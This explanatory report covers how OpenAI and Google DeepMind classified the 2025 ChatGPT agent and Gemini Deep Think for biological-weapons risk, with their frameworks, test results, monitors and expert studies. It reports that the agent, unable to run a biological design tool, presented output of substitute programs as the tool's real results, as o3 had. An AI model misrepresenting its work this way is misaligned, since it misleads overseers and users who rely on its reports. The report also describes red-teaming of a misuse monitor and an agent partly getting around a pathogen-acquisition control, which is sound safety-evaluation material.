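# How OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted on possible biological-weapons capability in their 2025 models before confirming it

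## The thresholds the two companies had set for biological risk

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with added protections against its use for biological weapons, although neither had established that its model was capable enough to need them. OpenAI was first, on 17 July, with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that this was the first OpenAI product to be given that classification.

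Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed on 1 August with the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Deep Think is a reasoning model that tests several hypotheses in parallel. The laboratory judged that the model had enough technical knowledge in some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios to set off an early warning, and that it needed to study the model further to decide whether it had reached the corresponding threshold. Both companies described their choice as precautionary. Each had found that its model might meet its threshold, but had not confirmed that it did.

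"High capability" and "early warning" are technical terms from policies that the companies wrote for themselves. OpenAI's policy was its Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's was its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), version 2.0 (February 2025).

### Capability thresholds and how companies test for them

Both policies are voluntary, and policies of this kind are recent. OpenAI issued its first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind issued its own in May 2024. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) note that developers agreed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish such frameworks, and suggest that the companies may have hoped, in part, to avoid outside regulation.

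Each framework is built around a capability threshold, which describes something a model can do that, without countermeasures, could create an unacceptable risk of severe harm. A company could instead set a limit on the risk itself, such as the probability of an attack, or on the computing power used to train a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), an industry body's comparison of its member companies' biological thresholds, explains that capabilities have become the usual choice because risk is very hard to estimate and computing power is a poor guide to danger. The Forum also found that six companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had settled on variants of the same threshold. All of these variants concern whether a model gives people with little scientific training substantially more help towards a biological weapon than they could get elsewhere.

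That extra help is called uplift, which is the improvement in what a person can do with a model compared with a stated baseline without it. If a textbook explains a laboratory procedure as well as a chatbot does, the chatbot provides no uplift. An attacker who gained information from a model would still need a laboratory and materials to make a weapon. For that reason, the Frontier Model Forum treats the threshold mainly as a trigger for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

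Companies test for these capabilities before release because they cannot count on learning from the first misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms that are immediate or cannot be remedied, and OpenAI adds in a footnote that it may need safeguards against harms that have never happened.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so tests that meet refusals can understate what an attacker could get by bypassing them. OpenAI therefore tests a "helpful-only" version, which it trains not to refuse, and gives it tools and its most capable settings. OpenAI still regards the scores as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might draw out more capability. Google DeepMind likewise ran its capability tests on Deep Think without the mitigations it added for release.

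Each developer publishes a model's test results, limitations and safeguards in a document that OpenAI calls a system card and Google calls a model card. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category and the reasoning behind a release, but keeps the right to summarise or redact this information. Google DeepMind withheld the details of the threat models it used for Deep Think. Outsiders can therefore read each company's conclusion but only part of the evidence for it.

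### OpenAI's High threshold

OpenAI tracks three fields under the framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

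OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so the High threshold covers neither people with no training nor specialists. Help to specialists falls under the Critical level, which a model reaches if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. The High level concerns putting known threats within reach of more people, and OpenAI associates it with a marked rise in the likelihood and frequency of terror attacks by non-state actors.

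"Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Help that a rival's chatbot already gives therefore still counts towards High. The Frontier Model Forum sees good reason to fix a year, because if the baseline moved with the technology, each new model might look like a small step while absolute capability kept rising. It also warns that a fixed year may prove too rigid as the surrounding risks change.

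The definition doesn't include a quantity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum site GreaterWrong, objects that the threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The Frontier Model Forum makes a milder version of this complaint about the whole industry, saying that every company describes uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" but there is no agreed way to measure it. Two careful people could therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a model is High.

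If OpenAI classifies a model as High in biology, it must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company, and it must protect the model itself with security controls. The safeguards have to cover every plausible known route to severe harm. OpenAI can show this by arguing that users cannot extract the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable damage, that only trustworthy people have access, or some combination of these. For security, it lists practices such as strict limits on staff access, layered defences, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. The overall standard is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. According to the GreaterWrong critique, that phrase is too vague to bind anyone, because OpenAI does not state what level of assurance would be enough.

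OpenAI can therefore release a model rated High if it meets certain conditions. This was new in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Version 2 also removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said it had never used in practice. Coggins and colleagues argue that this change encourages the company to release models of medium capability without extra safeguards, though they also report that OpenAI had already released its o1 model with a medium rating in biology under the old rules.

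### How OpenAI decides that a model is High

OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. For each test it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that signals the model may have reached the capability. The results go into a Capabilities Report, which is sent to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members.

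SAG then has three options. It can determine that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend nothing further. Or it can ask for what OpenAI calls a "deep dive", which gathers slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations, and tests by specialists who probe the model for dangerous help.

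The determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how far SAG trusts the tests, rather than any single score. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as current best practice because, it says, one evaluation will hardly ever show beyond doubt that a model has crossed a biological threshold. It concedes that the field does not yet know which combination of evidence would show this.

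The text barely covers the case in which SAG reviews all the evidence and still cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The closest provision, at the start of the chapter on safeguards, commits OpenAI to start work on the corresponding safeguards if a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination. It does not require those safeguards to be finished before OpenAI releases a model whose status is unresolved, and it gives no rule for classifying such a model. OpenAI also writes that it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound and takes the uncertainty into account, but it does not explain how. The GreaterWrong critique considers this a gap, because a lower bound shows the least a model can do, while safety depends on the most it can do. A company can estimate the upper end by adding a safety buffer to its results to allow for what better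 testing would have found, but OpenAI does not mention one.

However, the framework does not forbid OpenAI from treating a model as High before determining whether it has crossed the threshold. It also does not specify how likely a crossing must be before SAG may act. The July 2025 decision therefore relied more on discretion than on a rule.

Once a model counts as High, a second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out how someone could still cause severe harm with it, how well each protection works and what risk remains. SAG can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and may reject SAG's advice or decide without its participation. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework requires no safety measures, because even its strongest provisions are requests that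 leadership can set aside. Their conclusion is fair about the chief executive's powers, but it gives little weight to a sentence in the appendix that lets the board of directors reverse a decision "where necessary", though the value of that power depends on the board's willingness to use it.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that such a release has happened, judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The company has kept the framework in force since, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

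### Google DeepMind's CBRN Uplift Level 1

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Despite the name, the CCL for weapons of mass destruction corresponds to OpenAI's High threshold, not its Critical threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes a CCL as a level at which a model, without mitigation measures, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could contribute to such harm, then the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. The company says it chose the levels conservatively and that it is unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

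A model reaches CBRN Uplift Level 1 if someone can use it "to significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures that serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The baseline, given in a footnote, is the same actor without any generative AI.

In practice this baseline is close to OpenAI's, the tools available in 2021. The definitions differ more in the people they describe, since OpenAI defines its novice by training, while Google DeepMind defines its attacker by resources and does not define "low-resourced" further. The harm also differs, at least on paper, because Google DeepMind's level concerns causing a mass casualty event and OpenAI's concerns creating a known threat. Google DeepMind's level also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which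 OpenAI moved to a list of research subjects in version 2 of its framework.

Google DeepMind recommends security at about level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND for a model that reaches this threshold. The security is meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who holds them may be able to remove the safeguards. Level 2 is modest, and the same framework recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind reasons that a leak would be highly damaging, but that the low-resourced actors whom the threshold concerns are unlikely to be able to steal a model.

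### From early warning to safety case

The FSF procedure starts well below the CCL. Google DeepMind regularly runs what it calls early warning evaluations on its most powerful models, and also on any model that might represent an exceptional jump in capability. When it launched the first version of the framework, the company explained that it wanted to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a CCL (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*).

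Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for each set of evaluations. A model reaches this threshold when it might reach the CCL before the next round of tests. The threshold must therefore be below the CCL by at least as much as models tend to improve between rounds, and if progress speeds up, Google DeepMind can lower the threshold or test more often. A model that triggers an alert may still be well short of the CCL, or it may have improved so much since the last round that it has already passed the CCL as well.

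If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind has committed to assessing how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL) and analysing the risk, with internal and external experts as needed. It sets no deadline for this assessment and no standard of proof for ending it, so a model can go without a verdict on the CCL for as long as the company considers the question open.

The assessment feeds into a response plan. If the model is far from the CCL, the plan may only call for more testing. If the available mitigations look inadequate, Google DeepMind may pause release or even further development. The usual measures fall between these two: securing the weights, training the model to refuse, filtering, and monitoring for misuse. One or more of Google's internal governance bodies, such as the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, must review and approve the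 plan.

A stricter process applies to a model that has reached the CCL. The laboratory has to write a safety case, a structured, reviewable argument that it has reduced the risks to an appropriate level. It builds the safeguards, tests them against attempts to break them, and revises both the safeguards and the argument until the two match. General release, meaning release to the public without significant restrictions on who may use the model or how, can come only after the governance body has found the safety case adequate. Helen King, the laboratory's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that if a model were reaching a CCL without appropriate mitigations, "then we would not be launching". After release, the laboratory updates the safety case as it learns from further attacks on the safeguards.

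Google DeepMind qualifies its framework more heavily than OpenAI does. It calls the framework exploratory, phrases many steps as intentions, and says that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the next version to September 2025, so version 2.0 was in force when Deep Think came out.

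The two policies differ most in how they handle a model whose status is uncertain. Under the FSF, such a model has reached the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind must assess it and prepare a response plan while the question of whether it has reached the CCL stays open. An alert doesn't automatically trigger any particular safeguard, but it meant that Google DeepMind could report Deep Think's status in the framework's own terms. OpenAI's indicative thresholds also signal that a model may have reached a capability, but they apply to single tests and lead to deliberation by SAG, not to an intermediate status for the model. OpenAI's table of thresholds contains only High and Critical, so a model that might be High has to be classed as either High or below it. In July 2025 OpenAI could record its doubt only in its wording, by announcing that it would "treat" the launch as High.

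## OpenAI's models just below the threshold, February to June 2025

On 25 February 2025, nearly five months before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI warned in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that its models were close to the High threshold in biology. Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web over many steps and writes up what it finds. OpenAI built it on an early version of o3, the reasoning model it released in April, and later described ChatGPT agent as a member of the same family.

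OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected them to cross that threshold "in the near future" if capability kept rising at the current pace. OpenAI said it was investing more in safeguards and in harder, more realistic tests. It also urged others to prepare for a time when lack of information would do little to hold attackers back, for example by guarding the physical materials more closely.

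### How OpenAI rated deep research

The first version of the Preparedness Framework still applied in February, so SAG rated deep research on the old scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. It chose Medium for CBRN risks. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* records that SAG had already recommended the same rating for the smaller o3-mini.

In that version, OpenAI called a model Medium if it meaningfully improved the ability of existing experts to create a known threat. A model was High if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat, or if it enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a threat. OpenAI concluded that deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which put it at Medium.

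Medium was also the highest rating at which the old rules allowed a release. If a model had reached High, OpenAI would have had to lower the rating with mitigations before launch.

Two groups of specialists gave OpenAI some support for the Medium rating. Biosecurity experts from the firm Signature Science tested whether a version of deep research without the final safety training could come up with new biological threats. They found it better than OpenAI's earlier o1 model at connecting separate pieces of knowledge, but it could not produce ideas that were both new and technically feasible. None of the 31 scenarios in the analysis reached a High or Critical level. That evidence concerned help to experts. OpenAI talked to a second group about help to novices, and they thought the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by the model to create a biological threat.

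The second group's opinion is weaker evidence than it may seem, because these experts relied on the test results OpenAI showed them and on limited use of the model. "Fully enabled" is also a high standard, since it excludes a novice who gets most of the way with a model's help. OpenAI did not settle how to count such partial help in either version of its framework.

### The biology results for o3 and o4-mini

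OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April, one day after the date of version 2. In the models' system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that SAG had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached High in biology and chemistry or in either of the other two tracked fields.

The biology results came from four tests, all of which OpenAI had also run on deep research:

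- **Long written questions.** OpenAI wrote these with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. They cover sensitive information at five stages of creating a threat. Another OpenAI model marked the answers, and a biosecurity expert checked that the marking was sound.
- **Virology troubleshooting.** These are 350 unpublished multiple-choice questions from the organisation SecureBio about laboratory experiments, some of which involve images.
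- **ProtocolQA.** OpenAI took 108 questions in which someone has inserted serious errors into published laboratory procedures, and removed the multiple-choice options. The model reads what happened when a scientist followed the faulty procedure and must explain how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test.
- **Tacit knowledge.** This is a second, unpublished set of questions written with Gryphon Scientific. The answers are things that people learn by doing the work or by knowing others in the field, and that outsiders would struggle to look up.

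| Test | Human scores | Deep research, February | o3 and o4-mini, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions | None reported | Above 20% at every stage, without safety training | Above 20% at every stage, in helpful-only versions |
| Virology troubleshooting | Average 40% | 55% as released; 62% without safety training | Above 40% |
| ProtocolQA | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | 27% to 28% as released | Below 54%; below 42% except for one version of o3 |
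| Tacit knowledge | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | 68% to 72% | Above 63% but below 80% |

OpenAI could no longer learn much from the first two tests about how close a model was to the threshold. OpenAI said the long written questions were reaching saturation, the point at which models score too well for a test to distinguish between them. Even the older GPT-4o beat the human average on virology troubleshooting.

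ProtocolQA left more room for improvement. The highest score in February was 28%. By April, the helpful-only version of o3 with web browsing was the only model tested that scored at least 42%, the median expert's score. Part of that rise may have come from the web, because OpenAI adapted the test from a published set of questions and warned that online discussion of them could have affected the scores. The tacit knowledge questions had never been online, and on those the models scored higher than most of the individual experts but lower than the experts' consensus answers.

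In its brief explanation of the classification, OpenAI said that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, but said the capability might be an early sign of what was coming. OpenAI had rated deep research Medium in February on essentially the same finding. Version 2 had no Medium level, so in April OpenAI classified o3 and o4-mini only as not High.

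OpenAI did not say which result kept the models below the threshold, and it reported the biology results without the indicative thresholds that version 2 requires it to set in advance. The High threshold concerns what a novice can do with a model compared with the tools of 2021, and none of the four tests measured this. Falling short of expert consensus may have mattered, since no model matched it on either ProtocolQA or the tacit knowledge questions. But a model might help a novice considerably without matching a panel of experts, or answer expert questions well and still leave a novice unable to do the laboratory work.

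The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute also had early access to the models. The US institute tested their biological and cyber capabilities. The UK institute tested both of these, along with chemical capabilities, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI's system card summarises other outside assessments, on autonomy, deception and hacking, but not either institute's findings on biology.

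In the framework it had issued the day before, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, but that systems with that capability would come soon. The card for o3 and o4-mini repeated the February warning about being "on the cusp" almost word for word. The ProtocolQA scores suggest that o3 was closer to the threshold than deep research had been, but the warning did not reflect this difference.

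### Safeguards that the framework did not yet require

Neither model reached High, so OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report for them, but it added new protections anyway. The main one was a reasoning monitor, a separate AI system that checks conversations for biological and chemical risk and can block the model's answer.

OpenAI tested the monitor on conversations from a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers out of a model. In about a thousand hours, the red-teamers flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. When OpenAI simulated its blocking rules on these, the monitor missed four and caught 98.7%. The exercise did not include attackers who change their approach after the monitor blocks them. OpenAI said it relied on human monitoring to address this. It also filtered harmful material out of the training data, trained the models to refuse high-risk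 biological requests, and was developing classifiers to find risky prompts and act against the accounts behind them.

This early work fits version 2's provision that OpenAI starts developing safeguards once a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold. It also let OpenAI try the protections on real users while, by its own assessment, a failure was less dangerous than with a High model.

### The forecast of 18 June

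OpenAI made a firmer prediction in June, saying in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High. It worried that the models could help people with minimal expertise recreate known threats and give skilled attackers further help. It wrote that the need for access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier, but not an absolute one.

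OpenAI said that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and that they could not definitively predict misuse in the real world. For example, a high score on troubleshooting questions is much more alarming if failed experiments are what usually stops an attacker than if the main obstacle is getting materials. Researchers can't safely find out which is true by watching people try to build a weapon.

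The closest substitute is a wet-lab uplift study, which measures how much a model helps novices with harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. OpenAI said it was investing in such studies but was "preparing and implementing mitigations now" rather than waiting for the results. Citing the size of the possible harm, it said it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

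OpenAI's decision to add safeguards before the uplift studies were finished was more significant than its statement against waiting for an attack, which commits it to little because hardly anyone would defend waiting. The decision meant that OpenAI was already prepared to act on indirect evidence. In June, however, it used such evidence only to justify safeguards and preparation. It still described o3 and its other current models as below the High threshold, and had not yet classified any model as High without definitive evidence.

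By then, OpenAI had put "initial versions" of its full set of protections on many of those models, including o3. The full set combined training models to withhold detailed laboratory guidance, automated monitoring that can block answers, human review, account suspensions and security for the model weights. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board had reviewed the approach. OpenAI said running the early versions had helped it improve its technical systems and fix problems in its human review process. It also announced a biodefence summit for July with government researchers and non-governmental organisations.

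On the same day, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected some of o3's successors to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. OpenAI gave no date for the first of them. Heidecke said the company was not yet dealing with completely new biological threats and was more worried about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with", which matches the wording of the High threshold.

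Heidecke also told Axios that 99% accuracy, or even one failure in 100,000, would not be enough for the safeguards. "We basically need, like, near perfection," he said. The monitor that OpenAI had tested in April caught 98.7% of unsafe conversations, well short of what he said a High model would need. The comparison is a little unfair, because red-teamers had picked those conversations for being hard to handle and the monitor was only one of several layers of safeguards. Heidecke expected people to catch and stop harmful uses that the automated systems missed.

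OpenAI's rival Anthropic had already taken this kind of step in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*.

### What OpenAI had in place before July

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July, 29 days after the forecast. It had therefore predicted a High model, and had been running early versions of the safeguards, before it announced that it would treat one as High. The July decision is thus unlikely to have been a hurried response to a surprising test result. However, OpenAI said that it runs its biology tests regularly during training, so it may already have seen results from unreleased models when it made the forecast in mid-June. It did not say whether the forecast was based on any such results.

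The early work also made a cautious classification easier. In February, OpenAI would have had to bring a High rating down before release, using protections it was still building. By July, the framework allowed it to release a High model with adequate safeguards, and it had already tried many of the safeguards it needed on o3. If SAG was unsure about a new model, it could choose High without forcing OpenAI to build safeguards from scratch or abandon the launch.

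## ChatGPT agent: the test results and the decision

SAG recommended a High designation. OpenAI gave its reasons in the system card of 17 July. It acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence, but said that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and that it had observed an "incremental improvement" over them. It believed that although each recent gain might look minor in isolation, together "steps like these can move the model across the High capability threshold". It described its response to this "cumulative progression" as precautionary.

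The decision covered both chemistry and biology, but most of the evidence concerned biology. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category.

OpenAI didn't name any test result that had changed its mind. Its case is based on a trend, so it depends on whether small gains can add up to something that single comparisons miss, and whether the agent's results contain a small gain of this kind.

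### How small gains can add up

A company could overlook progress if it compares each model only with the one before it. Suppose four successive models score 42, 45, 48 and 51 on a test, each with a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points. Because both scores in a comparison contain error, the interval for their difference is wider: plus or minus the square root of 5² + 5², or about 7 points.

Each 3-point step could therefore be anything from a 4-point loss to a 10-point gain, so no single step is statistically significant. Even the 6-point rise from the first model to the third could be chance. But the 9-point rise from the first model to the fourth has an interval of about 2 to 16 points, which excludes zero. If the company compared each new model only with the previous one, it would find no clear improvement in any of the three comparisons and miss a real one.

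Real scores are harder to interpret than these. OpenAI calculates its intervals by resampling a model's repeated attempts at the same questions, and it warned that this can make them too narrow on small tests. The method captures how much a model's answers vary between attempts, but it doesn't capture all of the uncertainty that comes from some questions being harder than others. With wider intervals, even more of the small steps would look like noise.

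The example supports OpenAI's point about overlooking progress, but it can't show that a model has crossed a threshold. The fourth model might have reached the dangerous capability if a score of 50 marked it, but all four would be well short if the mark were 70. OpenAI has not said what score on any of its biology tests corresponds to the High threshold, so its argument depends heavily on the premise that the earlier models were already close.

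OpenAI had asserted since February that its models were on the cusp of dangerous capability, without showing how it reached that conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected to this before the agent came out. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he added that OpenAI did not explain which results would change its mind. He thought o3's scores, if anything, suggested that it already had dangerous capability. If he was right, OpenAI's premise understated its models' capability, which was already above the threshold before the agent came out.

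### The four question tests

OpenAI gave the agent the same four sets of biology questions that it had given o3 in April.

| Test | Human scores | ChatGPT agent | Compared with OpenAI's earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions | None reported | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing also above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting | Average 40% | Above 40% | No higher |
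| ProtocolQA | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Below 42% | Highest score |
| Tacit knowledge | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Above 63% but below 80% | Also between 63% and 80% |

The long written questions could barely have distinguished the two models. OpenAI had already said in April that models were close to saturating this test. It did not explain what a score of 20% means for a novice, and concluded only that models with web access seem able to put together information about all five stages of creating a threat.

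The agent scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting either, even though OpenAI tested a helpful-only version with browsing switched on, which should have helped. As before, all the models beat the human average.

SecureBio, which wrote those questions, also has a newer version called the Virology Capabilities Test. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI rate it well above other published biology tests as a guide to real risk, because it targets practical knowledge of virology laboratories. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. That figure isn't comparable with the 40% average in the table because the two come from different versions of the test, as Wallace, Watkins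 and colleagues (2025) indicate in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

SecureBio tried the agent on 25 questions chosen from the newer test, 15 that o3 usually got wrong and 10 that o3 reliably got right. Like o3, the agent got the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong.

On ProtocolQA, the agent got the highest score of any OpenAI model but was still below the median expert, who scored 42%. In April, OpenAI had reported 43% for o3 with browsing. By July it had done more to remove contamination, which occurs when a model finds the answer online instead of working it out, and o3's score had fallen below 42%. OpenAI's best published score on this test therefore went down between April and July even though it had a better model, and part of the rise it had reported in the spring did not reflect real troubleshooting skill.

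It is also unclear how much a high score on ProtocolQA would matter. Ho and Berg point out that the errors in the questions are artificial and that an attacker could look up the correct procedure, which is public.

The tacit knowledge questions are unpublished, so contamination is less of a concern. Every model in OpenAI's comparison scored above the 80th-percentile expert and below the experts' consensus. Browsing improved scores somewhat, but OpenAI did not specifically describe the agent as better than o3.

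This test also leaves out physical skill. Multiple-choice questions generally can't test what Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work with their hands. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics overstate how much this matters, since virologists do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. Still, a model can match experienced laboratory workers' knowledge without being able to pass on their physical skill.

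Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on any test of this kind is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a good score is ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of the real work. The agent scored too well on most of these tests for OpenAI to dismiss the risk, but it scored about as well as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High.

### Where specialists found a difference

The best evidence of progress came from eight members of SecureBio's AI group who, OpenAI reported, had used a helpful-only version of the agent for research. They judged it about equal to o3 on tasks that benefit little from finding and combining several sources, and better than o3 on tasks that benefit a lot. They thought the ability to find and combine sources gave the agent some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

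SecureBio's most striking result came from World-Class Biology, an unpublished test of knowledge that only a few scientists have. SecureBio selected ten questions from it that o3 typically got wrong and that require a thorough literature search, for instance because the answer appears in a single publication. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

With only ten questions, the agent would have got four or more right about one time in 20 even if its chance on each had been just 15%, o3's average. Choosing questions that o3 fails also favoured the agent, since a model with different strengths but no greater overall ability would tend to beat o3 on them. The result fits SecureBio's judgement that the agent was better at research, but it can't show how much better.

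However, the agent scored below o3 when SecureBio tried ten questions from each of two other unpublished tests, one on practical work with human pathogens and one on general molecular and cellular biology. During this testing, the agent appeared to stop working as an agent. It answered after one reasoning step of about 15 seconds instead of running a long series of searches and programs. These scores are therefore weak evidence of what it could do when working properly.

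On longer tasks the results were mixed:

- **Designing DNA fragments.** SecureBio asked the agent to write code for a common laboratory technique, and it got a perfect score in nearly every run.
- **Acquiring a pathogen.** This computer-based task tests whether a model can get around an established control. The agent partly succeeded, and it could avoid an error that had tended to stop earlier models.
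- **Using a biological design tool.** The agent could not install or run the software. It wrote substitute programs and then presented their output as the real tool's results, which o3 had also done after similar failures.

Two SecureBio virologists then spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found its citations and links more accurate than those of earlier models, which made it easier to get information from obscure publications. They could also combine requests for background, experimental design and practical help in a single exchange, which they thought provided a clearer route to harm.

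OpenAI's 2021 baseline includes search engines, so in principle a determined person could have found the same papers without the agent. The agent adds speed and some of the judgement needed to know which papers matter. That could help a novice a great deal, because a novice may not know what to search for, but SecureBio did not measure this effect with novices. In February 2026, two of SecureBio's leaders wrote in *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) that it was still an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk.

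OpenAI also had experts from Signature Science run the same kind of exercise on the agent that they had run on deep research. The agent could bring together published work effectively, but the experts found no significant uplift in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous, and they rated no attempt as Critical. This is useful evidence that the agent had not reached Critical, OpenAI's higher threshold, but it has little bearing on High, which concerns novices and known threats.

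### The seven experts and their doubts about novices

OpenAI's most direct evidence on who might benefit came from seven outside experts in biosafety and biosecurity. Each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the agent, then completed a survey. They gave it an average success rating of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

Testers found ChatGPT agent strongest at answering questions, where it approached the level of a subject-matter expert. It did worse at carrying out tasks, such as operating biological design software, possibly because of technical faults and incomplete responses. This is a little surprising, since the product's main novelty was its ability to carry out tasks. Faults in the early version may have hidden some of its capability.

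The experts saw "substantial potential" for the agent to give users significant uplift and thought it could compress days of research into minutes. But they expected the largest benefits to go to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. An inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology, would still need practical skills and the ability to tell good advice from bad. According to the OpenAI card, the model gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

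This matters for the classification because the undergraduate is close to OpenAI's definition of a novice, while the graduate student with laboratory experience is arguably beyond it. So the experts were most confident that the model could help people who fall between the novices of the High threshold and the experts of the Critical one. But they thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice, who might eventually find and correct the model's mistakes.

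The experts also gave only their opinions about uplift. The exercise did not measure it, because no novices attempted tasks with the agent's help. The survey asked the experts to compare the agent with other models and resources they knew, but OpenAI did not publish their answers, so readers cannot tell whether they saw a clear gain over o3.

### The novice quiz study

OpenAI ran one study in which people without biological training used the agent. It first tried the method on experienced red-teamers who had no background in biosafety. Then a contractor recruited people with training in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not in biology.

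Participants spent at least a day getting used to the agent before taking two 60-minute quizzes, one about the toxin abrin and one about anthrax. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, and markers gave partial credit for specificity and completeness. Participants took one quiz with search engines and other resources but no language model, and the other with ChatGPT agent.

| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent | Difference | Rough 95% interval for the difference |
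|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points | −3 to +15 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points | −13 to +11 points |

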